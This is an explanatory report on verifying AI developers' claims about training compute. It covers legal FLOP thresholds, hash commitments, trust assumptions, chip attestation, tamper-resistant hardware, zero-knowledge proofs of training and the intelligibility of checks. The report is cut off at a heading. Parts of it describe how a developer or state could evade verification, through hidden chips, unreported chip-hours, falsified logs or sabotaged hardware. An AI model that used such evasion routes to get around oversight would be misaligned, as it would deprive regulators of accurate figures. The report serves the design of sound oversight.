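# Designing compute-verification mechanisms that regulators and the public can understand and adopt

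## What compute verification checks

Compute verification means checking what AI developers or states say about the chips they own and the work those chips do. *Compute* is processing work, or the capacity to do it. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States now use amounts of compute to decide which AI models fall under special rules, and several proposed international agreements would cap those amounts. Such rules have little effect if nobody can tell whether a reported figure is true.

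Suppose a company says that it has not trained any model above a legal size limit. Its records of its training runs would be a start, but because the company wrote them, an outsider would want some way to confirm that the chips did the work in the records and that nobody changed the records afterwards. Even perfect records of every run the company admits to would not rule out an undisclosed run, either on the same chips at other times or on other chips somewhere else. So the outsider also needs a count of the company's chips and some reason to think the count is complete.

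Researchers borrow the terms *prover* and *verifier* from computer security. The prover is the party whose chips and claims are being checked, and the verifier is the party that checks the claims or relies on the check. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early design for checking AI training, is meant for a government overseeing a company on its own territory or one government overseeing another. Shavit assumes a prover that may gain from breaking the rule but will break it only if it can still look compliant. This assumption fits most companies and many states. A prover that refuses to admit inspectors is a different problem, which better checking methods won't solve.

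### Measuring a training run

AI chips are processors that do huge numbers of multiplications and additions at once. Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference model. The chips sit in data centres, which are buildings that supply power, cooling and cabling. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes centres that house tens of thousands of chips. Many developers rent this capacity from a cloud company. The chips have two main uses, training and inference. *Training* repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model (its parameters) until the model performs well, which takes weeks or months for a large model. *Inference* runs the finished model to answer requests. A single training or inference job is called a *workload*.

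Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a decimal number. FLOP measures the amount of work, while FLOP per second measures speed. A *GPU-hour* is one AI chip running for one hour. Inspectors will find this unit easier to use because they can count chips and hours.

Converting between the two takes one assumption, the speed of a chip in real use. Take a run of 10²⁶ FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) on chips that each deliver about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second:

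- 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds of chip time
- 2.5 × 10¹¹ ÷ 3,600 ≈ 69 million GPU-hours
- 69 million ÷ 100,000 chips ≈ 694 hours, or 29 days

The assumed speed is well below the chip's rated maximum because chips in a large cluster spend a lot of time waiting for data from one another. It is also the least certain figure in the calculation. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes a worked example from the European Commission's guidelines that equates 370,000 hours on H100s with 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. That implies about 4.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which would reduce the estimate from 29 days to 24.

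An annex to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines for companies that provide general-purpose models gives two methods for estimating training compute, one based on hardware and the other on the model's architecture. The hardware method is the one described above, and works back from chips and hours. The architecture method uses the size of the model and its training data. For the common kind of language model, training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Another of the examples that PPC Land quotes is a model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹² gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which matches the Commission's figure.

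A verifier can check the two routes against each other. At the speed assumed here, training that small model should have taken about 52,000 GPU-hours. If the data centre's logs record 500,000 for it, either most of those hours went to something else or the run went very badly, and the verifier has reason to ask for an explanation.

### The numbers now in law

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 51*, consolidated text of July 2026). The Commission can change this threshold as technology develops. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the guidelines also set a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, above which a model is presumed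 to be general-purpose.

California's compute threshold is ten times the EU's. The state's SB 53 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", so arithmetic on whole numbers counts too. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further rounds of training on a model that already works). Singer, Bateman and colleagues report in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that the law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

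Crossing either threshold brings duties to assess and report, not a ban. So far, hard caps appear only in proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists four proposed international agreements with strict limits on a training run, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. This thousandfold difference greatly affects how many chips a training run could use.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Where the number appears | GPU-hours | Chips needed to finish in 29 days |
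|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | EU guidelines, marker of a general-purpose model | 69,000 | 100 |
| 10²⁴ | Lowest cap in the proposed agreements | 690,000 | 1,000 |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | 6.9 million | 10,000 |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 | 69 million | 100,000 |
| 10²⁷ | Highest cap in the proposed agreements | 690 million | 1 million |

To rule out a secret training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, a verifier must look for a facility the size of an industrial complex. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes only a thousand chips, or a hundred chips running ten times as long.

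In the EU, the developer produces the compute figure that the law relies on. WilmerHale notes that providers must keep records of how they made their estimate, and PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the estimate must be accurate to within 30 percent. That margin is reasonable for engineering but makes a fixed threshold hard to apply, because a model with an honest report anywhere between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP could be on either side of it.

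Deliberate misreporting is a bigger worry than honest error. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) examined the arrangements in the EU, the UK and the United States (an executive order that the government revoked in January 2025) and found that all of them relied on figures the companies reported themselves. None had an independent technical means of checking that a reported figure was accurate or that the company had disclosed every relevant run. Ansari did not cover California's SB 53, whose drafters anticipated this problem. When the state's Department of Technology makes its yearly recommendations on the law's definitions, it must consider whether parties other than the developer could verify that a model is covered.

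### Why compute is the thing to check

In its 2025 brief *Verification of Frontier AI*, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board considered checking something closer to the actual concern than compute, such as what a model can do or what went into it, which a regulator might reasonably prefer. The Board starts from the premise that nobody can yet read a model's inner workings reliably enough to vouch for them to another party. It gives five reasons why compute is easier to verify.

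Advanced AI requires compute, and the amount used in training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. At that pace, the tenfold gap between the European and Californian thresholds is about twenty months of growth. Large amounts of compute are detectable because they need buildings and power. Compute is also quantifiable, and it is excludable, meaning that a supplier can withhold a chip, whereas anyone with a copy of an algorithm can make another. Finally, its supply is concentrated. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, so a verification system would need the cooperation of fairly few firms.

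The main argument for checking chips is that the alternatives are less practical to verify. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that data and algorithms take up very little physical space, so they are easy to hide. Electricity is easy to meter, but it has so many other uses that accounting for all of it would require intrusive checks on unrelated activities. Chips are bulky enough to find and specialised enough that it is fair to ask their owners to explain how they are used.

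Proponents acknowledge most of the limits of this case. Compute is a stand-in for capability. As Baker and colleagues concede, a rule such as "fewer than X FLOP" may fail to capture the harm it was meant to address, and better algorithms let developers do more with the same X. Shavit adds that a model built for social benefit and one built for crime can use identical hardware and differ only in code and data, so counting chips cannot distinguish them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also warns that developers can rent capacity in another jurisdiction. These are reasons not to rely on compute alone, but none of them shows that another ingredient would be easier for an outsider to check.

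### Two separate tasks

Every scheme has to show both that the prover used its declared compute as stated and that there is no hidden compute, meaning compute the prover has not reported.

Checking what declared chips did is separate from checking that a company declared all its chips. Suppose a company declares 60 chips and reports what each of them did in March. An inspector reruns samples of that work, and every result matches. If the company also has 40 chips in a building it never mentioned, the inspector's finding about the 60 is still correct, but it doesn't show what the other 40 did. In a second case, the inspector finds all 100 chips and correctly concludes that there are no others, but the company falsely declares that all 100 spent March answering customers' requests when half of them were training a model.

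Baker and colleagues divide each task in two. A declaration can be false, or it can be true and describe something the rules forbid. Hidden compute can be in an undeclared building, or it can be unreported hours on declared chips. Those unreported hours are easy to underestimate. Suppose a company with 100,000 declared chips accounts for 70 percent of their time and says they were idle for the rest. Over a year, the other 30 percent comes to about 263 million GPU-hours, enough for nearly four runs of 10²⁶ FLOP.

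The division also helps in judging a scheme, because a prover that wants to cheat will pick the route least likely to get it caught. If a scheme would expose a false declaration 95 percent of the time and an undeclared site 20 percent of the time, its chance of catching a sensible cheater is about 20 percent, and raising the 95 to 99 would not change that. Baker and colleagues note one exception to this rule of thumb, a prover that spreads small violations over several routes at once.

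Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals and found much more on checking known facilities than on finding unknown ones. Many proposals resemble *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025), which describes re-running part of a chip's work to confirm that a declared use took place as stated. Yet it is hard to know where to start looking for unknown facilities. Using data from the research group Epoch AI, Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips can be traced to the company that owns them. They expect further research to identify the owners of much of the rest but still leave roughly a million chips without a known owner, about ten times the 100,000 needed for the run in the calculation above.

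### Sealed envelopes

Checks on declared compute depend on the company's records. The regulator wants to be sure that the company did not alter them after learning what inspectors would ask, but the company does not want to hand them over in advance because they contain trade secrets. Sealing the records in advance satisfies both. For example, the company could seal its training log in an envelope in January and give it to the regulator, who may not open it. If a question comes up in June, the regulator inspects the seal and the company opens the envelope in front of them. The regulator then knows that the log is the one from January.

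The digital version of the envelope is a *commitment*, which relies on a *hash*, a short fingerprint that a fixed public recipe computes from a file of any size. With the standard SHA-256 recipe, the fingerprint is always 64 characters long. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and the smallest change gives an entirely different one. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash. To commit to a log, the company sends the regulator the log's hash in January and keeps the log itself. In June it hands over the log, and the regulator recomputes the hash and checks that it matches the one from January. If the company commits to each day's log separately, the regulator can choose a few days to inspect without seeing the rest.

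A regulator could work out an easily guessed secret from its hash. If a company committed only to its number of chips, for example, the regulator could hash every number up to a million in moments and see which one matches. To prevent this, the company adds a long random number to the file before hashing it and reveals that number only when it opens the commitment.

A commitment records what the prover claimed and when, so the prover can't change it later, but the claim may still be false. Commitments help because the prover must settle on one account before it knows which parts will be tested. Shavit's design tests the account using snapshots of the model that chips occasionally save during training. The prover supplies hashes of those snapshots and of the matching training transcript, which holds the data, the settings and the intermediate versions of the model. The prover and verifier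 then check together that training according to the transcript would have produced the snapshots.

Hashing an entire large model after every training step would take a lot of computation. *Verde* (2025), a method for settling disputes between two parties who report different results for the same training job, instead hashes at intervals. If the final hashes differ, a referee finds the first interval where the two parties' hashes differ, has the trainers redo that interval with more frequent hashes, and repeats the process until only one step is left to examine. Hashing less often during training means more recomputation if a dispute arises.

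Two runs of the same training job on different chips can differ in the last decimal places, and even that small a difference means their ordinary hashes won't match. *Training Witnesses* (2026), a design for recording each training step so that others can challenge it later, therefore uses a different type of fingerprint for the model's parameters. It lets a verifier relate a later version of the model to a committed one by geometry, roughly by how close together they are. The training data still gets a conventional secure hash, along with a second one that lets a verifier check any fragment of the data.

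## Trust assumptions: what each side must take on faith

A *trust assumption* is something a party must believe, without being able to check it, for a scheme's verdict to mean anything to that party. Suppose a regulator recomputes a log's hash in June and it matches the one from January. The match shows that the log hasn't changed only if nobody has a practical way to make two logs with the same hash and the regulator's own computer does the comparison correctly. The regulator would see the same match if either belief were false.

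A scheme's other drawbacks are easy to confuse with its trust assumptions. Suppose an inspector reruns a randomly chosen one in a hundred of a company's declared jobs. A single false job will probably go undetected, though a company that falsifies 300 jobs has about a 95 percent chance of getting caught. This is a technical weakness, which the inspector can measure and reduce by rerunning more jobs. The chips and electricity for the reruns are a cost. The reruns also create a privacy risk, because they need the company's data, which someone on the inspection team might copy. The trust assumption is that the inspector's computer would report a mismatch.

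These categories can overlap. The privacy risk also involves an assumption by the company, which can't see whether the inspector kept a copy of its data and has to trust that it didn't. An assumption can also become a known weakness when someone finds a flaw. Intel's Trusted Platform Module, a component that protects secret keys, had a high security certification, and its users had to assume that it worked. Baker and colleagues note that a graduate student with a laptop broke it in 2020.

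### Two parties, two lists

Nuclear inspectors have struggled with this problem for decades. An inspector wants to confirm that an object is a real warhead, but its owner does not want to reveal the design. They could agree on a machine that measures the object and shows only pass or fail. But an owner who builds the machine and controls the room can rig it to show a pass on demand, as Princeton Engineering (2019) explains. If the inspector builds it, the owner has to worry about what else it records. Kütt and Glaser's *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019) therefore sets two separate requirements for the device.

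The verifier mainly fears false evidence, such as invented records or chips that sign untrue statements. The prover mainly fears theft of its model, code, training data or customers' data. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya (2026) plans for the worst case, in which each party is a government that works with all its domestic companies and has some of the world's most capable hackers.

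*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) says that the verifier may have secrets too. A test of whether a model knows how to make biological weapons may contain that knowledge, and a prover that sees the test in advance can prepare a model to pass it. The prover has to trust the verifier not to treat honest faults as violations. Cankaya points out that a failed hash check could come from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit, and that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every such fault as cheating.

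### The trusted computing base

The *trusted computing base* of a check is the hardware and software that must work correctly for the check to be sound. If the check compares two hashes, the base is a short program and the computer it runs on. If it reruns a training job, the base includes AI chips, their drivers, an operating system and networking equipment. A smaller base gives an attacker fewer places to hide something and a reviewer less to read. Baker and colleagues give the example of Linux, which has millions of lines of code and has had more than 1,000 security flaws discovered in recent years. Some hypervisors, programs that keep several systems on one machine apart, have only tens of thousands of lines. One security expert told them that such a program could suit even high-stakes uses after extensive auditing.

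It also matters who has to trust the base. A regulator and a company can each compute a hash on their own computer, so each needs to trust only its own machine (*unilateral* trust). Rerunning a secret training job is harder, because the company won't load its data onto a machine the regulator built, and the regulator won't trust results from a machine the company built. If they share one machine, both must trust it (*mutual* trust). *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report that Harack co-wrote, proposes a data centre that both sides verify. Cankaya instead proposes that each side bring computers that it alone trusts and compare the results, so that both sides need to inspect only simple parts such as optical splitters.

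Mutual trust is hard to establish because a modern chip is too complex to inspect fully. According to Ansari, an H100 has 80 billion transistors. Factories control how transistors behave by adding tiny amounts of other elements, called dopants, to the silicon. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by altering only the dopants. Because they added no circuitry and left the layout unchanged, the sabotage was nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope.

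Baker and colleagues are more hopeful. They propose taking a random sample of chips apart layer by layer and scanning them. They cite work suggesting that this could expose even some sabotage that adds no ordinary digital logic. However, a modern chip can have up to 100 layers, and the inspection destroys it. Even a perfect match with the published design would not rule out a backdoor in the design itself.

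In three decades of trying to build electronics for nuclear verification that rival states could both trust, researchers succeeded only with extremely minimal custom chips, according to Cankaya. Kütt and Glaser went back to a 1970s microprocessor for this reason. A scheme that needs both sides to trust an AI chip would therefore have to solve a problem that nobody has solved for much simpler devices.

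### Attestation by secure areas on chips

The technical option closest to everyday use is *attestation*, a signed statement by a chip about what it is or what it is running. It relies on a *trusted execution environment*, a secure area that keeps a program and its data separate from everything else on the machine, including the owner's other software. The industry sells this as confidential computing, and Harack notes that Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips support it. A typical check has five steps:

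1. The chip maker gives each chip a secret signing key that the chip's owner cannot read.
2. When the chip starts, a feature called secure boot lets it load only system software that an approved party has signed. The approved party is usually the chip maker.
3. The prover and verifier read the code of a test program and agree to it. They then send their data to the secure area in encrypted form.
4. The secure area runs the program, and the chip signs the result together with a hash of the software that produced it.
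5. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects from the agreed program.

The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have tried a version of this. They inspected the code together and ran it on private data from more than one organisation. Harack thinks the approach could work at scale today.

The verifier still has to trust that the chip maker kept the keys safe and approved no dishonest system software. It must also trust that the prover, which has physical control of the chip, has not broken into the secure area. The prover relies on the same secure area to keep its data from the verifier. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in such technologies from Intel and its competitor AMD. Hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after manufacture, so a serious one could require replacing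 millions of chips. Harack considers confidential computing probably good enough for commercial models but warns against relying on it if a country like the United States or China tried hard to break it.

The verifier could depend less on the chip maker if it took over the maker's authority to approve system software, as Baker and colleagues suggest. But the prover would then be running software that the verifier controls, so the prover would have to take more on trust.

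Attesting to one job also doesn't show what the chip did during its unreported hours. Baker and colleagues outline a way to make chips record all their work, but it would need secure boot that the owner can never switch off.

### Open, tamper-resistant hardware

*Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or flexHEG, would replace a chip maker's private design, which others must take on faith, with one that anyone can inspect. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version in which a sealed enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and a small open-source processor. This processor handles everything that goes into or out of the AI chip. It can sign claims about the chip's work and block work that breaks an agreed rule.

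If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate mechanism wipes the secret keys and can also blow microscopic fuses so that the AI chip never works again. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) keeps this mechanism self-contained so that nobody can trigger it remotely, which matters to a prover worried that a rival could switch off its data centres. For verification, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), it is enough that nobody could tamper with a large number of devices without leaving evidence. Destroying the chip is for schemes that must guarantee how chips will behave in future. Ansari also argues that tamper evidence is the right standard, by analogy with the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections.

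The rules in the small processor would need updates, and whoever controls the updates controls the chips. Petrie and colleagues propose that the processor accept an update only if a set number of authorised parties sign it. If five of seven signatures were required, for example, any five parties could impose a change and any three could block one. The processor might also stop the chip from working unless it received an update every few months. To protect owners from ever stricter rules, Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could always return to a basic set of rules that everyone approved at the start.

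Publishing the design lets both sides look for backdoors in it, but they still have to trust that the factory built what the design shows, so the sabotage problem returns, though for a much smaller chip. Both sides would have to monitor the supply chain, which Petrie and colleagues believe they could do through random inspections and other measures. The verifier also relies on the enclosure to withstand tampering by a state's engineers, and the prover relies on the signatories not to collude against it. Ansari adds that a single small processor is a single point of failure, and that nobody has published how much it would slow down the AI chip.

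A prototype project aimed to build units from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 each, without trying to meet all the security requirements. A finished product is much further away. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang estimate in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026) that custom verification chips in general would take six to ten years, and open designs longer because countries would have to agree on them. They favour a competing approach, so they have reason to stress the delay, but their estimate includes certification and installation across whole data centres, which prototypes avoid.

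### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. A company could use one to show a regulator that it followed a declared training procedure on data it had committed to. The regulator would see only hashes and a short proof.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains the general method. The prover rewrites the computation as a huge set of equations and commits to the values that should satisfy them. Random challenges then test those values, and a prover making a false claim would almost certainly fail. Anyone can check the finished proof in milliseconds to seconds. They must still assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for anyone to solve in practice, but they don't need a chip maker to vouch for the result.

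*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) specifies what such a proof establishes. If the verifier accepts, then, except with negligible probability, there is a set of data and intermediate results that satisfies the declared training program, within rounding tolerances. A trainer that skipped or reordered updates, changed the settings or used data outside the permitted set would fail verification. The proof hides the training examples and the intermediate results.

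Many schemes still expose one trade secret, the training procedure. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that zero-knowledge proofs of training do not hide this procedure, because the public proof or checking program effectively contains it.

The main obstacle has been the computing time that proofs require. *zkDL* (2023), presented as the first zero-knowledge proof for deep-learning training, handled models with tens of millions of parameters. Xia and colleagues report that for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving a single step of fine-tuning now takes two to four minutes on a data-centre chip, about a thousand times longer than the step itself. This type of fine-tuning changes only a small add-on to the model. At the same ratio, proving the 29-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP described earlier would occupy the same 100,000 chips for about 79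 years.

#### The 2026 roadmap

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues avoid most of this cost by proving random samples of the training. Their design also deals with an awkward mismatch. Earlier systems convert a model's arithmetic into a form that suits the proof, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips did. The new design would check the chips' actual arithmetic, rounding included, and would keep the model's architecture private. It works as follows:

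1. Before training, the company publishes a combined hash of its training specification, its data and the model's starting parameters. It can add a limit, such as a maximum number of FLOP.
2. The auditor picks random training examples. The company runs one full training step on them and proves that the step followed the specification.
3. During training, the chips hash selected intermediate results at every step, and the company publishes these hashes in a chain. A network tap, which copies traffic between servers, supplies an independent set of hashes.
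4. The auditor picks a step and some random entries in its results. The company reruns that step and proves that the entries match the earlier hashes and follow from the declared calculation.
5. Each proof also updates a running total of FLOP and shows that the total is still below the limit.

The auditor checks only a sample of the entries in a result, so the assurance has a known error rate. If a fraction *f* of the entries is wrong and the auditor checks *k* of them, the chance of missing every error is (1 − *f*)ᵏ. In this design the auditor checks 4,605 entries. If 1 percent of entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is about 10⁻²⁰, which is negligible. If 0.1 percent are wrong, the chance is about 1 percent, and reducing it to 10⁻²⁰ requires checking ten times as many entries. This is a technical weakness in the sense used above, since the auditor can calculate it and reduce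 it by checking more entries.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that, for a model the size of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the company would spend an extra 2 to 10 percent on training, or $2–10 million on a $100 million run. Most of that pays for making the chips give exactly the same result every time, which normal training does not require. Proving one complete step would take about seven hours on 1,024 chips and cost roughly $14,000. A realistic mix of large and small checks would cost about $326,000, and checking only the total compute might cost $15,000–25,000. The estimated cost of identical results is based on measurements on eight chips and a model with 7 billion parameters. The proving costs are calculations, and the proving speed they assume may be optimistic.

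Even this design requires some trust in equipment. Without a network tap as an independent check, a company could publish consistent hashes for a training run that never took place. If the auditor owns the tap, the auditor has to trust the device and its installation. A network card with attestation would be easier to install, but would again require trusting the card's maker. The company must trust that the tap reveals only the agreed hashes.

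The roadmap lists thirteen open problems. The riskiest is producing a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the part of a training step that works out how to change each parameter. Nobody has done this for a full language model in the chips' own arithmetic, and failure would force a redesign. The design also does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their parameters for each token), reinforcement learning or training spread over several data centres. The first two are increasingly important for the most capable models. A large run may also contain hundreds of silent hardware errors that look like deliberate changes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, which would be mid-2029 if work had started when they published.

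### Comparing the lists

With self-reporting, the verifier has to believe the company about everything. An auditor who reads the logs can find mistakes and inconsistencies if the auditor is competent and independent and the logs are complete. Ansari considers this kind of monitoring feasible now, since cloud companies already record chip-hours, power draw and network use for billing and other purposes. When the cloud company is separate from the developer, a log would be false only if the cloud company made a serious error or took part in the deception. But one provider's logs do not cover computing that the developer rents elsewhere or runs on its own chips.

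| Method | What the verifier must trust | What the prover must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reporting | The prover, for every figure | The verifier, to protect any confidential figures |
| Auditor reading logs | The auditor; whoever kept the logs | The auditor, to protect the secrets in the logs |
| Attestation | The chip maker; the secure area, even with the chip in the prover's hands | The chip maker; the secure area, to keep data from the verifier |
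| FlexHEG | The factory and supply chain; the enclosure; the parties that sign updates | The factory and supply chain; the parties that sign updates |
| Zero-knowledge proof (2026 roadmap) | The mathematics; the public checking program; the network tap | The mathematics, to hide its secrets; the network tap, to leak nothing |

With every one of these methods, the verifier also needs some reason to believe that the prover has no undeclared chips elsewhere.

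### When the chip maker is in the verifier's country

Suppose the United States uses attestation to check a Chinese data centre that runs on Nvidia chips. Nvidia is an American company, so American officials may be comfortable relying on its signing keys. They would still have to trust that nobody has stolen those keys, because a statement signed with a stolen key would look the same as one from the chip. Their comfort may also be misplaced because the most advanced chips are mostly made in Taiwan.

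China would have to trust that the US government had not gained access to the secure area by asking or ordering Nvidia to help. Cankaya thinks rival states are unlikely to trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, "let alone their own". If China were checking an American data centre that used the same chips, it would instead worry that Nvidia was helping the prover produce false evidence. A treaty would probably need checks in both directions, and China would have a reason to reject Nvidia's assurances in both.

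How much trust attestation requires depends on who is checking whom. A Californian regulator and a Californian developer may both be content to rely on Nvidia's chips. The European Commission has less reason to trust those chips when it checks an American developer, because the developer and the chip maker answer to the same foreign government.

### When only a few hundred people can read the proof

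Suppose researchers solve all thirteen problems and also eliminate the need for the network tap. A company publishes a proof that its training run stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP, and people can accept it without trusting the company, a chip maker or any official. But only a few hundred people in the world understand the proof system well enough to find a mistake in it.

Anyone could run the checking program. A member of parliament who ran it would learn that it had accepted the proof, but not whether it counts FLOP the way the law requires or whether its code has errors. A cryptographer could investigate those questions, but the member of parliament would have to take the answers on trust. In practice, the public would be trusting the few hundred experts who can check the program instead of trusting the company.

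Trusting these experts could still be better than trusting a chip maker. They would work in different countries and for different employers, and any of them who found a flaw could publish it for the others to confirm. Outsiders have no similar way to confirm that a chip maker kept its keys safe. But the group of experts is small, and some members would probably work for the companies whose proofs they were supposed to criticise.

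An audited log is easier to understand than a cryptographic proof but requires more trust. Most people can follow the claim that 100,000 chips ran for 694 hours and therefore used about 69 million GPU-hours, and a journalist could ask sensible questions about it. But they would have to trust the auditor and the log, and a cryptographer would not think the simplicity justified that trust. A regulator that switched from the log to the proof would reduce what specialists have to take on faith but leave most legislators less able to notice a mistake.

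## What it takes for regulators and the public to follow a check

What the audited log has and the cryptographic proof lacks is *intelligibility*, the degree to which people without specialist training can follow what a check claims, how it works and when it would fail. Suppose a regulator announces that a company's declared chips did no training run above 10²⁶ FLOP last year, and that inspectors tested the company's records by rerunning 300 pieces of work chosen at random. People can understand this announcement at three levels:

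- *Understanding the claim* means knowing what the announcement covers. It covers declared chips only, so the company could still have trained a larger model on hidden ones.
- *Understanding the catch* means seeing why a false record would probably have come to light. The company committed to its records before it knew which pieces the inspectors would choose. If 1 percent of the pieces were false, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time.
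- *Repeating the check* means rerunning some of the work oneself, or sending an expert of one's own choice to do it.

A legislator has to understand the claim exactly, because legislators decide whether the law should require it. One who thinks the announcement rules out secret data centres will wrongly believe the law has dealt with them. The regulator's engineer needs all three levels, since the regulator's verdict depends on the engineer's work. A journalist needs the claim and the catch to ask good questions, such as who chose the 300 pieces and when. Most citizens will learn only the claim, but they still depend on somebody they trust, perhaps a university or a campaign group, being able to repeat the check and complain in public if it fails.

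### The argument for simplicity

The case for simple verification has three premises. A scheme works only if the losing side of a dispute accepts its verdict. People accept a verdict when they can follow the steps that led to it. More people can follow a simple scheme than a complicated one. If these premises hold, designers should be willing to give up some other benefits for simplicity.

A check needs to persuade whoever has the power to ignore its verdict, who may not be the losing side. A company that loses in court has to pay its fine whether or not the evidence persuaded it. But the court has to follow the evidence well enough to rule on it, and the company's lawyers will attack whatever the judge finds obscure. Between states there is usually no such court, and a government that rejects a verdict can leave the agreement.

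People's acceptance of a technology doesn't seem to depend much on whether they can follow how it works. Few passengers can explain why an aircraft stays up, and few shoppers know how encryption protects their card numbers, yet they fly and shop. They trust these systems because anyone can see the record of results. Crashes make the news, and stolen money shows up on a bank statement. Airlines also lose when an aircraft crashes, whereas a company that passed a compute check it should have failed would gain from the error, and nobody else might ever notice.

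Passengers can also rely on aviation experts, who broadly agree with one another, whereas experts on AI verification disagree widely. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that expert estimates for hardware-based checks between states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". A new scheme with no track record and no expert consensus has to rely more on people being able to follow it.

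The last premise is true, but acting on it may lead to weak checks. A designer who always chose the simpler option would prefer a company's own log to a zero-knowledge proof. Designers can avoid this problem by using complicated machinery for the verification and adding a separate, simple procedure that would expose its mistakes. Outsiders then need to follow only the simple procedure. Election officials have more experience with this arrangement than anyone else.

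### Germany's voting machines

In Germany's 2005 federal election, about two million people voted on electronic machines made by the Dutch company Nedap. Thirty-nine voting districts used them, according to the Library of Congress (2009). The machines stored votes only electronically and displayed or printed the totals at the end of election day. Germany's national institute for measurement had tested a sample machine and the Interior Ministry had approved the type, but the ministry refused to publish the test reports because they contained company secrets.

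Each machine could also print two checksums, short fingerprints similar to hashes, so that officials could compare its software with the approved version. But the machine's own software calculated the checksums, so a dishonest program could have printed the values officials expected.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held in its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* that the use of the electronic voting machines it reviewed had been unconstitutional. It said citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting "reliably and without special expert knowledge". The Court reasoned that falsifying a paper election takes a lot of effort and is likely to be discovered, while one change to a program can affect every machine that runs it.

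The Court rejected official testing, secure storage and criminal penalties as substitutes for the missing public check. Even publishing the source code would contribute little, because only specialists could evaluate it, and they would do so long before election day. The judgment still allowed the use of computers. A machine could print a paper record for the voter to check before casting the vote, or a scanner could count ballots marked by hand. The Court did not order the repeat election that one complainant wanted.

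Compute verification doesn't have to meet this standard. The Court derived it from the role of elections in a democracy, and citizens have no comparable right to inspect a company's data centre. Even for elections, the Court allows exceptions that serve other constitutional aims. It accepts postal voting, for example, because it lets more people take part. The judgment is a legal argument and offers no evidence about what voters understand. Its distinction between approving a device in advance and checking the result afterwards still applies to compute verification. A regulator that relies on attestation by chips is relying mostly on advance approval, and an outsider who asks why the result is right will hear that specialists approved the equipment.

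### Software independence

Three years before the ruling, Rivest and Wack (2006) gave engineers a test for this kind of problem in *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems*. They call a system *software-independent* when a bug or hidden alteration in its program, even one that nobody has noticed, can't make the wrong candidate win without leaving evidence that someone could find. The Nedap machines failed this test because their software made the only record of the votes. A scanner that counts paper ballots passes because a hand count would reveal a wrong total. Rivest and Wack also define a stronger form, in which officials can correct the wrong outcome without rerunning the election.

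This test is easier to meet than the German one. Some cryptographic voting systems are software-independent because an expert could detect a wrong outcome from the published data. The Court asked for a check that ordinary citizens could carry out, and left open whether any method other than an independent record of each vote would qualify.

If a company's software adds up its GPU-hours and the regulator sees only the total, the regulator cannot tell whether a bug or deliberate falsification in the software has changed it. If the regulator also has meter readings that the software cannot alter, it can compare them with the total and detect a large enough discrepancy. A legislator or journalist can also follow a comparison between two columns of figures.

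### Risk-limiting audits

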